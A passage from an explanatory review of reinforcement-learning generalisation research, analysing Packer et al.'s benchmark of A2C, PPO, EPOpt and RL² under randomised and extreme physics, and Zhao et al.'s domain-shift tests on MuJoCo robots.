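A robot with one extreme value is also not always easier to control than a robot with three. Suppose that only the ratio of power to density mattered for Hopper. With a power of 1.10 and a density of 1,500, both at the top of E, the ratio would be within about 2 per cent of its default. A density of 1,500 with the default power would cut the ratio by a third, and this robot is in the untested region. The two changes would not cancel so closely in the actual Hopper task, because friction matters too and only the torso becomes denser. But some corners of E could well be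 easier than some of the mixed cases. Packer and colleagues recognised that difficulty depends on combinations, giving the example that a very light, long pole is hard to balance, and they built R and E to include settings of varying difficulty.

Kirk and colleagues classify designs like this one by the parameter values used in training and testing. A researcher using a simulator with adjustable parameters can train on one value of each, a few values or a full range, then test inside or outside the training range. The test gets harder as more parameters fall outside that range at once.

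By this classification, training on R and testing on E (RE) is extrapolation on every parameter at once. Packer and colleagues did not test agents with only one parameter outside its training range. They also did not test combinatorial interpolation, which would require leaving some combinations of parameter values out of training, such as a heavy torso with low friction. R draws each parameter independently, so it covers all the combinations.

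Training and testing on R (RR) is a mild form of interpolation. The policy is trained on a new robot in each of 15,000 episodes, then tested on 1,000 more robots drawn from the same parameter ranges. Kirk and colleagues discuss a similar setup for video games, in which the agent trains on all of a game's generated levels except a few that researchers hold back. They consider it only a weak test of generalisation, because it rules out little more than memorising.

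Training on D uses a single training context and many test contexts. Kirk and colleagues note that benchmarks of this type have concentrated on visual changes, such as different colours or camera angles, because generalising from one context is so hard. When the physics changes instead, the policy must cope with changes in a quantity that was constant throughout training.

### Counting successes instead of reward

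An episode counts as a success if the agent reaches a stated goal:

| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| CartPole | The pole stays up for at least 195 steps |
| MountainCar | The car reaches the hilltop within 110 steps |
| Acrobot | The free end reaches the target height within 80 steps |
| Pendulum | The pendulum stays within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 steps |
| HalfCheetah and Hopper | The robot walks 20 metres |

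The CartPole threshold matches the reward threshold that EnvPool's *Classic Control* lists for the standard 200-step version. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so the goal and the return are nearly the same. They can differ widely for the walking robots, whose reward combines progress with penalties for electricity use and collisions.

A success rate is independent of the reward function and has the same clear meaning in every task, so it can be averaged across tasks. MountainCar's returns are negative and Hopper's can run into the thousands, so an average return over the two would mostly reflect performance on Hopper.

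A hopper that falls after 19 metres counts the same as one that falls on its first jump, so the success rate cannot show whether a policy fails gradually or suddenly as the physics changes. The agents also train on reward rather than success, so a policy that walks slowly to save electricity might earn a good return but miss the 20-metre mark.

The goals also stay the same when the physics changes, which can make them impossible to reach. MountainCar's equation allows a rough check, assuming that the "mass" in the table is the gravity number. Pushing in the direction of travel adds energy equal to the force times the distance covered. Climbing from the valley floor to the goal takes energy equal to about two-thirds of the gravity number. The car moves at most 0.07 per step, so it covers at most 7.7 units of distance in 110 steps. With a force of 0.0003 and a gravity of 0.0075, each in the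 middle of an E interval, the car could gain at most 0.0023 of the 0.0050 it needs, so no policy can succeed. About 7 per cent of E episodes combine a weak force with strong gravity in this way, and nearly all of them are impossible.

### Training and tuning

Packer and colleagues tested six algorithms: A2C and PPO, each on its own, with EPOpt, and with RL², a method for training adaptive policies. RL² uses a recurrent network and keeps the physical parameters fixed for each trial of two episodes. The network carries its memory from the first episode to the second, so it can use the first to find out how the robot responds.

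Every algorithm trained for 15,000 episodes, which RL² grouped into 7,500 trials of two episodes each. The test consisted of 1,000 episodes. For RL², these were the second episodes of 1,000 trials, so it had one practice episode on each test robot. Packer and colleagues consider this fair because a policy that keeps no memory between episodes would gain nothing from practice.

With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of a success rate due to random sampling is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Differences between training runs can be much larger, so Packer et al. repeated the whole experiment five times with new random seeds.

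They also searched over settings such as the learning rate and, for each algorithm, kept those that gave the highest success rate on the version used in training. Policies trained on R, for example, were never tuned on E. This partly addresses Whiteson and colleagues' earlier concern about designers who tune an algorithm to the test. The search covered 183 configurations for each of the 18 training versions (six tasks in three versions). With three tests per policy and five repeats, this came to about 49,400 evaluations.

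### Nine pairings and three scores

Three training versions and three test versions make nine pairings, which Packer and colleagues label with two letters, training version first. Five of them feed into three summary scores:

| | Tested on D | Tested on R | Tested on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on D | DD: Default | DR: Extrapolation | DE: Extrapolation |
| Trained on R | RD: not used | RR: Interpolation | RE: Extrapolation |
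| Trained on E | ED: not used | ER: not used | EE: not used |

Default and Interpolation are simply the success rates in DD and RR. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates:

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

Suppose an algorithm succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes in DR, 20 per cent in DE and 60 per cent in RE. The product of these rates is 96,000, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 45.8. The ordinary mean is higher, at 53.3. With a geometric mean, a high rate in one pairing cannot fully make up for a low rate in another, so even performance scores better.

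This effect is severe when one rate is close to zero. If DE fell from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the score would drop to 16.9. If DE fell to zero, the score would be zero, whatever the other two rates were. Ten lucky successes in 1,000 episodes could therefore raise the score from zero to 16.9.

The choice of pairings matters more than the choice of mean. DR and DE both use policies trained on a single set of parameters, so two thirds of the Extrapolation score measures how well a policy handles changed physics after training without any variation. This is a fair test of ordinary training but an odd one for methods designed to learn from variation. All the robots in D are identical, so the worst episodes that EPOpt selects differ from the rest only in starting position and chance. Learning to recognise the parameters likewise has no benefit for RL², because they never change.

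RE is the only scored pairing that measures whether varied training helps beyond the training range, but it has limited influence on the Extrapolation score. If RE in the example fell by half, from 60 to 30 per cent, the score would fall by only about a fifth, from 45.8 to 36.3. Comparing RR with RE isolates the effect of harder test conditions, because the same policies are used in both. The gap between Interpolation and Extrapolation also reflects a change in the training version.

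Some of the unused pairings would be useful. Comparing DD with RD would measure how much performance on the default robot a policy gives up by training on varied ones. In ER, every test value lies between two intervals that the policy trained on. Kirk and colleagues class such a test as interpolation, and it is more demanding than RR because the policy never trained on values in the range it is tested on.

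### Ranges chosen to make policies fail

Packer and colleagues picked all the ranges by hand, as was normal at the time. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) reports that earlier work on domain randomisation used hand-tuned distributions, and that the choice of distribution strongly affects how well the trained policies do in the real world. Packer and colleagues used R for both training and testing, so the choice of R affects both.

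Packer et al. chose the ranges so that a PPO policy trained on D would struggle at the corners of R and fail completely at the outermost corners of E. PPO therefore does worse in DR than in DD, and worse still in DE, partly because of how they set the ranges. The same policies would have looked more robust with narrower ranges, so the exact size of the drop does not measure how fragile reinforcement learning is in general.

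The rule that builds in failure applies only to the most extreme corners of E. E begins exactly where R ends, so a hopper with values just outside R also counts as extreme. The rule also concerns only policies trained on D, so it did not fix in advance how a policy trained on R would do in E. This makes RE more informative than DE.

Comparisons between algorithms are safer than absolute levels because every algorithm faces the same ranges, but they may not be entirely neutral. Settings chosen because PPO fails in them may not be as hard for A2C, which may have other weaknesses, and this could put PPO at a disadvantage in DR and DE.

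EE partly tests whether the extreme ranges are too hard. If policies trained on E succeed on E while policies trained on R do not, the task is possible and the failure in RE is a failure to extrapolate. If both fail, the settings may be impossible, or the algorithm may be unable to learn them in 15,000 episodes.

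## What Packer et al. found, and how far the numbers support the headline

Packer and colleagues drew two different conclusions from the same table of average scores. The first version of their paper, from October 2018, named EPOpt combined with PPO as the only method that beat the plain algorithms. The March 2019 revision had the stronger headline that "vanilla" algorithms generalise better than methods designed to generalise.

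The scores come from 49,410 experiments, in which Packer and colleagues also compared two kinds of network. The feed-forward network has two hidden layers of 64 units and no memory. The recurrent network is larger, with two layers of 256 units followed by 256 LSTM (long short-term memory) cells that provide memory. A2C, PPO and the two forms of EPOpt ran with both networks. The two forms of RL² need memory, so they ran only with the recurrent network, for a total of ten combinations.

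### How RL² learns within a trial

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, set out to train a network that could get better at an unfamiliar task within a few episodes, without any change to its weights. In Packer and colleagues' version, where a trial is two episodes with the same physics, training goes as follows:

1. At every time step, give the network the current state, its previous action, the reward it received and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
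2. Keep the hidden state when the second episode starts, and clear it only when the trial ends.
3. Use A2C or PPO to change the weights so that the total reward over whole trials goes up.

The name refers to two speeds of learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change slowly during training, while the hidden state changes quickly as the agent gathers experience of the current task. Reward is added up over the whole trial, so the agent has a reason to explore early.

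Duan and colleagues had some success with this. In small random mazes, their agent took an average of 52.4 steps to find the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it had evidently remembered something. But those figures come from their best training run, and Duan and colleagues report that results varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

### The average scores

These are the success rates averaged over all six tasks, with the standard deviation over the five repeats. FF stands for the feed-forward network and RC for the recurrent one.

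| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, FF | 78.14 ± 6.07 | 76.63 ± 1.48 | 63.72 ± 2.08 |
| A2C, RC | 81.25 ± 3.48 | 72.22 ± 2.95 | 60.76 ± 2.80 |
| PPO, FF | 78.22 ± 1.53 | 70.57 ± 6.67 | 48.37 ± 3.21 |
| PPO, RC | 26.51 ± 9.71 | 41.03 ± 6.59 | 21.59 ± 10.08 |
| EPOpt-A2C, FF | 2.46 ± 2.86 | 7.68 ± 0.61 | 2.35 ± 1.59 |
| EPOpt-A2C, RC | 9.91 ± 1.12 | 20.89 ± 1.39 | 5.42 ± 0.24 |
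| EPOpt-PPO, FF | 85.40 ± 8.05 | 85.15 ± 6.59 | 59.26 ± 5.81 |
| EPOpt-PPO, RC | 5.51 ± 5.74 | 15.40 ± 3.86 | 9.99 ± 7.39 |
| RL²-A2C, RC | 45.79 ± 6.67 | 46.32 ± 4.71 | 33.54 ± 4.64 |
| RL²-PPO, RC | 22.22 ± 4.46 | 29.93 ± 8.97 | 21.36 ± 4.41 |

Plain A2C and PPO do fairly well on varied robots if the training robots also vary. Feed-forward PPO, for instance, scores 70.57 on Interpolation. Both algorithms do worse on Extrapolation.

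Feed-forward EPOpt-PPO has the best Default and Interpolation scores, and feed-forward A2C has the best Extrapolation score. EPOpt-PPO leads A2C by 8.5 points on Interpolation and trails it by 4.5 on Extrapolation. With only five repeats, each difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so A2C's lead on Extrapolation is less certain than EPOpt-PPO's lead on Interpolation.

Most of the specialised methods did badly in every column, including Default, where the physics never changes, so they failed to learn the task rather than to generalise. Poor learning can also keep the drop in score between columns small. RL²-PPO's score fell by less than a point from Default to Extrapolation, the smallest fall among the algorithms that learned much at all, but only because it started at 22 per cent.

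### Hopper and HalfCheetah

The walking robots are the two tasks closest to the earlier experiments on EPOpt and adversarial training. All three rows for Hopper are for feed-forward networks:

| Hopper | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 15.5 ± 7.6 | 11.0 ± 7.0 | 1.6 ± 2.8 |
| PPO | 85.5 ± 7.0 | 39.7 ± 16.7 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 58.6 ± 47.5 | 80.8 ± 29.2 | 21.4 ± 16.6 |

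Recurrent A2C scored about the same as feed-forward A2C, and the other six combinations scored zero or close to it.

A2C barely learned to hop, so its score of 1.6 is weak evidence about extrapolation. PPO learned to control the default robot but scored only 39.7 per cent when it trained and tested on varied ones. Packer and colleagues describe this as a struggle to interpolate, but more likely PPO never learned to handle the variety. It trained on a new robot in every episode, so it had no small set of robots to memorise. EPOpt-PPO reached 80.8 per cent under the same conditions, so the variety could be learned.

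EPOpt-PPO's standard deviations are large because its runs either worked or failed. A mean of 58.6 with a deviation of 47.5 fits two runs near zero and three near 97 per cent. If the same two runs also scored about zero on Extrapolation, the other three averaged about 36, more than three times PPO's score. On Interpolation, the figures fit one poor run and four that averaged about 95. EPOpt-PPO did very well on Hopper when it worked, but anyone training it only once would have risked a failed run.

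HalfCheetah was easier, and more of the algorithms learned it:

| HalfCheetah | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, FF | 85.1 ± 19.7 | 92.0 ± 8.6 | 40.5 ± 8.3 |
| PPO, FF | 96.6 ± 3.8 | 95.0 ± 3.0 | 38.5 ± 15.1 |
| EPOpt-PPO, FF | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 53.4 ± 9.4 |
| RL²-A2C, RC | 88.0 ± 4.2 | 62.5 ± 29.2 | 40.8 ± 6.0 |

This is the clearest case of a gap between Interpolation and Extrapolation. The three feed-forward algorithms all succeed in more than 90 per cent of episodes on Interpolation, which tests them within the random range, but their success rates are 46 to 57 percentage points lower on Extrapolation. EPOpt-PPO does best in every column, and its runs here hardly differ on Default and Interpolation.

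Packer and colleagues also watched videos of the trained cheetahs. Those trained on default physics kept their bodies fairly level as they ran, while those trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer, twitching steps. The leaning gait was slower, but these cheetahs could recover after falling on their faces and keep their balance after violent leaps. Packer and colleagues suggest that the gait developed as protection against difficult settings, such as unexpectedly high motor power.

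That is plausibly how a robust policy looks on a robot, and it resembles the gentler push of −0.8x in the cart example. But the evidence is a description of videos from a single run, with no measurements of posture or stride. The success measure also leaves out most of the loss of speed, because a slow cheetah that covers 20 metres within the time limit counts the same as a fast one.

### Pendulum, where PPO failed to learn

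Pendulum has only two parameters, and A2C found it easy:

| Pendulum | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, FF | 100 ± 0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 90.3 ± 3.1 |
| A2C, RC | 100 ± 0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 79.6 ± 6.4 |
| PPO, FF | 0 ± 0 | 31.8 ± 40.1 | 0 ± 0 |
| PPO, RC | 73.3 ± 36.8 | 90.9 ± 7.8 | 61.1 ± 31.1 |
| EPOpt-PPO, FF | 100 ± 0 | 77.3 ± 38.9 | 54.7 ± 27.6 |
| RL²-A2C, RC | 100 ± 0 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 3.9 |

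Feed-forward PPO scored zero on the default pendulum in all five repeats, a failure unrelated to changed physics. DR and DE use the same policies, so PPO's Extrapolation score was also zero. About two of the five runs trained on varied pendulums seem to have learned the task, but the Extrapolation score could not reflect how well those policies did in the extreme range.

EPOpt-PPO reached 100 per cent on the default pendulum. Learning from the worst pendulums cannot explain its improvement over PPO, because all the pendulums in that version are identical. EPOpt-PPO also used more data for each update. It collected 100 whole episodes between updates, or 20,000 time steps on this task, while PPO collected trajectories of 128 to 512 time steps. The larger batches may well explain the improvement.

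This also affects how to read EPOpt-PPO's results on the other tasks. EPOpt kept every episode for its first 100 iterations, so for 10,000 of its 15,000 training episodes it was PPO with very large batches. It learned from only the worst tenth of episodes in the last 50 iterations. Rajeswaran and colleagues had included a comparison in which EPOpt kept every episode throughout. Packer and colleagues did not, so their results cannot separate the effect of the worst episodes from the effect of the batch size.

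### MountainCar, where the extreme version is easier

On MountainCar, the scores of A2C and PPO run in an odd direction:

| MountainCar | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, FF | 79.8 ± 11.4 | 84.1 ± 1.3 | 89.7 ± 0.7 |
| PPO, FF | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 0.8 | 90.2 ± 0.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO, FF | 74.4 ± 37.9 | 84.9 ± 1.1 | 87.4 ± 5.1 |
| PPO, RC | 0 ± 0 | 63.4 ± 0.7 | 15.9 ± 31.7 |
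| RL²-PPO, RC | 0 ± 0 | 60.1 ± 0.9 | 31.3 ± 26.2 |

All three feed-forward algorithms in the table do better on Extrapolation than on Interpolation. To check whether this was because the extreme settings were easier, Packer and colleagues took A2C policies trained on the default car and drew a heatmap of the reward for each combination of force and mass. The reward was higher in the extreme regions, where most settings have a strong push. In a similar heatmap for Pendulum, the extreme regions were harder.

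The equation of motion explains both this anomaly and another one in the table. Suppose, as before, that the "mass" is really the gravity number in the simulator. A car that starts on the valley floor and pushes right all the time gets over the hill if its force is more than about 0.72 times that number. It is most likely to stall about three quarters of the way along, where it has done most of the climbing. The default car's force is 0.4 times the gravity number, so constant pushing fails. Averaged over the starting positions, constant pushing succeeds in roughly 62 per cent of the random settings and 80 per cent of the extreme ones.

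Five of the ten combinations scored almost exactly zero on the default car but between 58 and 66 per cent on the random version, with little variation between runs. A policy that had learned only to push right would score about the same. These agents probably never learned to rock back and forth, so their Interpolation scores of around 60 measure how many settings don't require it. The close match with the push-right policy also supports reading "mass" as gravity.

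The top Interpolation scores were close together, with the feed-forward versions of A2C, PPO and EPOpt-PPO all at 84 to 85 per cent. On Acrobot, both kinds of A2C and feed-forward PPO scored about 73 per cent. Such close agreement between different algorithms suggests that the remaining settings are too hard for any policy to solve within the time allowed. If so, these two tasks are of little use for distinguishing good algorithms from very good ones.

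### Whether variation made training more stable

Packer and colleagues found that training usually looked more stable when the physics varied. On CartPole, the training curves for the extreme version were closer together near the end than those for the default or random versions. Packer and colleagues suggest that RL²-PPO was so unstable on the default version because its large network overfitted to the episodes it had seen.

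The final success rates only partly support this. In seven of the ten combinations, the average score varied less between repeats when the policies were trained and tested on random physics than on the default physics. For feed-forward A2C, the standard deviation fell from 6.1 to 1.5. But for feed-forward PPO it rose from 1.5 to 6.7, largely because of the mixed results on Pendulum and Hopper.

### Why RL² did badly

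Packer and colleagues attribute the low scores of RL², the only method in the study that aimed for an adaptive policy, to the difficulty of training recurrent networks rather than to adaptation itself. Plain PPO had the same trouble, with a Default score of 78 with the feed-forward network and 27 with the recurrent one. They add that RL²'s partial successes depended on two implementation details, the extra layers in front of the LSTM and a penalty that kept RL²-PPO from changing its policy too fast.

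The amount of training was also small compared with the original work. For the maze task, Duan and colleagues list batches of 50,000 samples and up to 5,000 updates, or up to 250 million samples in total. Packer and colleagues trained for 15,000 episodes, which is at most 3 million time steps on CartPole and 15 million on Hopper. Duan and colleagues had identified the slow, outer learning algorithm as the bottleneck. In a test with 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, their agent collected 438.9 in rewards, compared with 463.7 for a near-optimal strategy. The same network matched that strategy when trained to imitate it, so it had enough capacity, and reinforcement learning had failed to find the right weights.

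In the 2019 version, Packer and colleagues tried different trial lengths, in case two episodes were too many to train on or too few to learn from:

| Episodes per trial | RL²-A2C: Interpolation | RL²-A2C: Extrapolation | RL²-PPO: Interpolation | RL²-PPO: Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 55.8 | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 46.3 | 33.5 | 29.9 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 41.1 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 15.6 |

Longer trials mostly worsened the results. On CartPole, the Interpolation score of RL²-A2C fell from 100 per cent with one episode per trial to 0.06 per cent with two. Acrobot was an exception, where the same algorithm's score rose from 20 per cent with one episode per trial to 58 per cent with two and 70 per cent with five, but this only brought it close to plain A2C.

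With one episode per trial, RL²-A2C is recurrent A2C with the previous action, the reward and the end-of-episode flag as extra inputs. It still scored lower on Interpolation than recurrent A2C without these inputs (65.2 against 72.2). Packer and colleagues conclude that RL² failed to use this information to learn about the physics, and that it needs a better architecture than a simple recurrent network.

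RL² did learn Pendulum almost perfectly when combined with A2C. Its Extrapolation score of 81.8 was close to recurrent A2C's 79.6 and below feed-forward A2C's 90.3, so there is no sign that the practice episode helped. These results don't rule out adaptive policies in general. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, later got much better results from recurrent agents on the same robots.

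### Why EPOpt failed with A2C

EPOpt failed even more completely with A2C. With the feed-forward network, the combination scored zero on the default version of every task except CartPole, where it scored 15 per cent. Rajeswaran and colleagues had presented EPOpt as a method that could be added to almost any algorithm of this family, so the result counts against it.

One possible cause is the method itself. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes "blindness to success", in which an algorithm that learns only from its worst episodes ignores its successful ones. In MountainCar, for example, the reward is −1 for every time step, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, so each failed episode of 200 steps has a return of exactly −200. If the car fails in 30 per cent of episodes, the worst tenth will usually all have returns of −200. The algorithm then has no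 differences in return to learn from, because it has already discarded the successful episodes.

Later research on worst-case training is motivated by the same weakness. *Return Capping* (2025) says these methods use data inefficiently because they discard a large share of episodes, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) says that learning only from the worst outcomes can be very slow.

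This cannot be the whole explanation, because EPOpt-A2C had 10,000 episodes of ordinary training before it began to discard any. A simpler cause may be that it made too few updates. Plain A2C updated its policy every 5 to 15 time steps, which allows thousands of updates in 15,000 episodes. EPOpt-A2C used 100 episodes per iteration, so it had only 150 iterations. PPO can learn more from each batch because it makes several passes over the data, whereas A2C normally takes a single step. Packer and colleagues tried raising the learning rate for feed-forward EPOpt-A2C from 0.007 to as much as 0.07, but that was evidently not enough.

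Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from the return they observe. When Rajeswaran and colleagues trained EPOpt without a baseline, its performance dropped very quickly once it switched to training on the worst episodes. A2C has a baseline, its critic, but the result shows that worst-case training can depend heavily on details of the underlying algorithm.

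### Do the vanilla algorithms generalise better?

The headline holds on average across all the combinations. The four vanilla combinations have mean scores of 65 on Interpolation and 49 on Extrapolation, compared with 34 and 22 for the six specialised ones. Only one specialised combination, feed-forward EPOpt-PPO, scored above 50 on Interpolation, while three of the four vanilla ones did. A researcher who chose a specialised combination without testing it first would probably have done better with a vanilla one.

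It is much weaker as a comparison between the best version of each approach. Here are the averages for the three leading feed-forward algorithms on different sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Score | A2C | PPO | EPOpt-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Interpolation | 76.6 | 70.6 | 85.2 |
| | Extrapolation | 63.7 | 48.4 | 59.3 |
| Without Pendulum | Interpolation | 72.0 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| | Extrapolation | 58.4 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
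| HalfCheetah and Hopper | Interpolation | 51.5 | 67.4 | 90.0 |
| | Extrapolation | 21.1 | 24.4 | 37.4 |

EPOpt-PPO beats PPO by 10.9 points on Extrapolation over all six tasks. Most of this gap comes from Pendulum, which PPO fails to learn, and without that task the gap shrinks to 2.1 points. A2C's advantage over EPOpt-PPO is also largest on Pendulum. Without Pendulum, A2C's lead on Extrapolation disappears and the three algorithms score almost the same.

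Dropping a task after seeing the results is an unfair way to pick a winner. For example, dropping Hopper, which A2C hardly learned, would widen A2C's lead over EPOpt-PPO from 4.5 to 9.3 points. Still, a ranking that is based on only six tasks and changes when one is dropped is a weak basis for a general claim about two families of algorithms.

HalfCheetah and Hopper matter most for judging overfitting in continuous control, and EPOpt-PPO leads on both scores there. It beats PPO by 13 points on Extrapolation, but the evidence is only suggestive because that difference is about twice its standard error and some Hopper runs failed. Ni and colleagues used these results to choose feed-forward EPOpt-PPO as the strongest specialised method to compare with their own. On CartPole, the order reverses, with Extrapolation scores of 94 for A2C, 86 for PPO and 74 for EPOpt-PPO.

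Packer and colleagues also tried more settings for some algorithms than for others. Based on the values they list, feed-forward A2C had 36 configurations on each training version, feed-forward PPO had nine and feed-forward EPOpt-PPO had three. (Counting this way for every algorithm gives the reported total of 183.) More configurations give an algorithm more chances of a lucky or well-tuned run, so the difference probably favoured A2C and makes EPOpt-PPO's lead on Interpolation more impressive.

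The conclusion of the 2018 version fits these numbers better. Packer et al. praise the vanilla algorithms' ability to interpolate, then add, "They are only outperformed by EPOpt when it is combined with PPO." Even this slightly overstates EPOpt's advantage, since EPOpt-PPO did not outperform A2C on average Extrapolation. The 2019 version drops the exception from its headline, although the scores had not changed.

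In 2019, Packer and colleagues also cited *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) as agreeing with them. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on limited sets of computer-generated levels from the platform game CoinRun. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and did best on unseen levels when every training episode used a new level. With 500 training levels, adding randomness to the agent's actions improved its test performance more than standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

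These results support the idea that plain algorithms generalise better after more varied training. They do not show whether specialised methods are worse, because Cobbe and colleagues tested neither EPOpt nor RL². In addition, the CoinRun levels differed in layout and obstacles rather than in physical parameters.

### The missing success rates

The success rates in DR and DE would best show how badly a policy trained on one simulator does when the physics changes. Packer and colleagues write that policies trained on the default version usually did significantly worse in R and worse still in E. But their tables combine DR, DE and RE into a single Extrapolation score, so readers cannot determine the size of the drop from them.

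A run with an Extrapolation score of about 53, close to EPOpt-PPO's average on HalfCheetah, could have three component success rates of 53 per cent each, or rates of 90, 80 and 21 per cent in any order. If the DE rate were 21 per cent, the policy trained on varied robots would have coped well with extreme ones, and the main weakness would be training on a single robot. If the RE rate were 21 per cent, varied training would have given little protection outside the training range.

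The drop from Default to Interpolation doesn't measure DR, because both the training and the test conditions change. On Hopper, PPO's Default score of 85.5 is for a policy trained on one robot, while its Interpolation score of 39.7 is for a policy trained on thousands. We don't know how often the first policy would have succeeded on the varied robots, which is what DR measures. PPO's Extrapolation score of 10.4 shows only that the success rates in the three pairings cannot all be high.

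## Does a high training score predict robustness? Zhao et al. (2019) on mass, friction, gravity and wind

Packer and colleagues did not publish separate success rates for policies that were trained on one simulator and then tested under changed physics. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) measured the resulting drop in performance directly in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also claimed that higher training return often comes with lower robustness, so researchers who pick an algorithm by its training return will often pick the least robust one.

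### Noise at every step and shifts that last an episode

The five tasks run in the MuJoCo simulator. Three use the walking robots Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and two use a cart that balances a single or double pendulum. For Walker2d and Hopper, Zhao and colleagues varied body mass, friction, gravity and a horizontal wind. They left out wind for HalfCheetah and changed only the masses of the cart and poles for the pendulums. For each training setup, they trained 12 policies with different random seeds, then ran each policy for 20 episodes in every test condition.

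The tests add random errors to the agent's observations and actions. They also change the physics in two ways. Environment noise redraws the parameters at every time step, like a gusting wind, whereas a domain shift draws them only once, at the start of the episode. Only a domain shift matches the changed physics in Packer and colleagues' test.

The cart from the background section shows why the timing can matter. Suppose the motor strength *k* is 0.6 or 2.2 with equal probability and the policy is a = −x, so each step multiplies the error by 0.4 or −1.2. If *k* stays fixed for the episode, the error grows without limit in half of the episodes. If the simulator redraws *k* at every step, the average squared error shrinks by a fifth per step, because

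½·(0.4² + 1.2²) = 0.8

An adaptive policy would do better with the fixed motor, because if *k* changes at every step, any measurement of it is immediately out of date.

### Drawing the parameters and scoring the result

Zhao and colleagues drew the parameters from a normal distribution centred on the training value. Its standard deviation, σ, sets the size of the shift. Small changes are always the most likely, and no value is off limits. Packer and colleagues instead made all values in a range equally likely and kept the extreme ranges separate from the random ones. (Zhao and colleagues' own comparison of the two studies misses this separation. It lists the earlier test as two uniform ranges around the default, one wider than the other.)

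Even when σ is as large as 0.4, about 38 per cent of the draws for any one parameter are within 0.2 of the default. If Walker2d's four parameters vary independently, about 78 per cent of the robots have at least one parameter more than 0.4 from its default, but only about 1 per cent have all four that far away. The test therefore covers the mixed cases that Packer and colleagues left out, such as a heavy robot on an ordinary floor. However, the average return at σ = 0.4 combines interpolation with extrapolation.

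To summarise performance over several sizes of shift, Zhao and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) of test return against σ:

AUC = sum over the tested values of σ of (step between values × average return at that σ)

A policy that keeps the single pendulum up for a whole episode gets a return of 1,000, and the best policies have an AUC of 999.9, so the step widths used to compute the AUC evidently add up to 1. One can therefore read the AUC as an average return over all the tested shifts.

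The AUC is useful when nobody knows how large the shift will be, but it doesn't show where a policy fails. Returns of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 0 at five sizes of shift give the same AUC as a return of 2,000 at all five. Before putting a policy on a robot, most people would want to know which pattern it follows.

### Walker2d: a clear drop, and little help from varied training

These are the average returns of PPO policies on Walker2d under domain shifts. One group trained on the default physics and the other on physics drawn with σ = 0.2:

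| Size of shift in the test | Trained on default physics | Trained on varied physics |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 3,725 ± 344 | 3,418 ± 549 |
| σ = 0.2 | 3,229 ± 409 | 2,985 ± 486 |
| σ = 0.4 | 2,462 ± 394 | 2,468 ± 342 |

The policies trained on default physics lost 13 per cent of their return at σ = 0.2 and 34 per cent at σ = 0.4. Training on varied physics (domain randomisation) did not clearly help. Policies trained this way scored about 240 lower than the default group on the distribution they had trained on, and matched it only at σ = 0.4. Each group had 12 policies and their returns varied widely, so none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant.

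Rajeswaran and colleagues had found that varying the robot during training nearly doubled Hopper's average return. Zhao et al. may not have seen a similar gain partly because the shift at σ = 0.2 was mild, which left little lost return to recover. Action noise of the same nominal size reduced the return of ordinary PPO far more, from 3,679 to 2,096, and training with that noise raised it to 3,044.

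Zhao and colleagues' heatmaps show that Walker2d was more sensitive to mass than to wind. The timing of the changes mattered much less than in the cart example. When the parameters changed at every step, PPO trained on default physics scored 3,134 at σ = 0.2 and 2,529 at σ = 0.4, close to its scores when the parameters stayed fixed.

### Smaller networks and other remedies

Over all five tasks, varied training looks better. Zhao and colleagues also tried four other changes to PPO, each of which might help a policy generalise:

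- A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 16 units instead of 64. For Walker2d, this cuts the policy from about 5,700 weights to about 660.
- A structured network, which splits the policy into a linear part and a nonlinear part.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of actions more random during training.
- Adversarial noise, which nudges the agent's observations in the direction that most increases the size of its actions.

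These are the AUC scores under domain shifts:

| Task | Plain PPO | Varied physics | Small network | Structured network | Entropy bonus | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,233 | 2,316 | 2,167 | 3,272 | 1,086 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,940 | 1,970 | 1,277 | 1,780 | 1,186 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 3,748 | 3,035 | 2,478 | 2,678 | 2,035 |
| Single pendulum | 942 | 999 | 999 | 821 | 1,000 | 406 |
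| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 8,174 | 8,032 | 8,007 | 7,437 | 6,667 |

Training with varied physics raised the score on every task, by 29 per cent on average. Much of this gain came from HalfCheetah, where the score doubled; the other four tasks gained about 12 per cent on average. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the 12 policies, only the gains on HalfCheetah and the double pendulum are clearly larger than chance variation. On Walker2d, the AUC rose slightly, but varied training gave no real advantage up to σ = 0.4, which suggests the benefit came at larger shifts.

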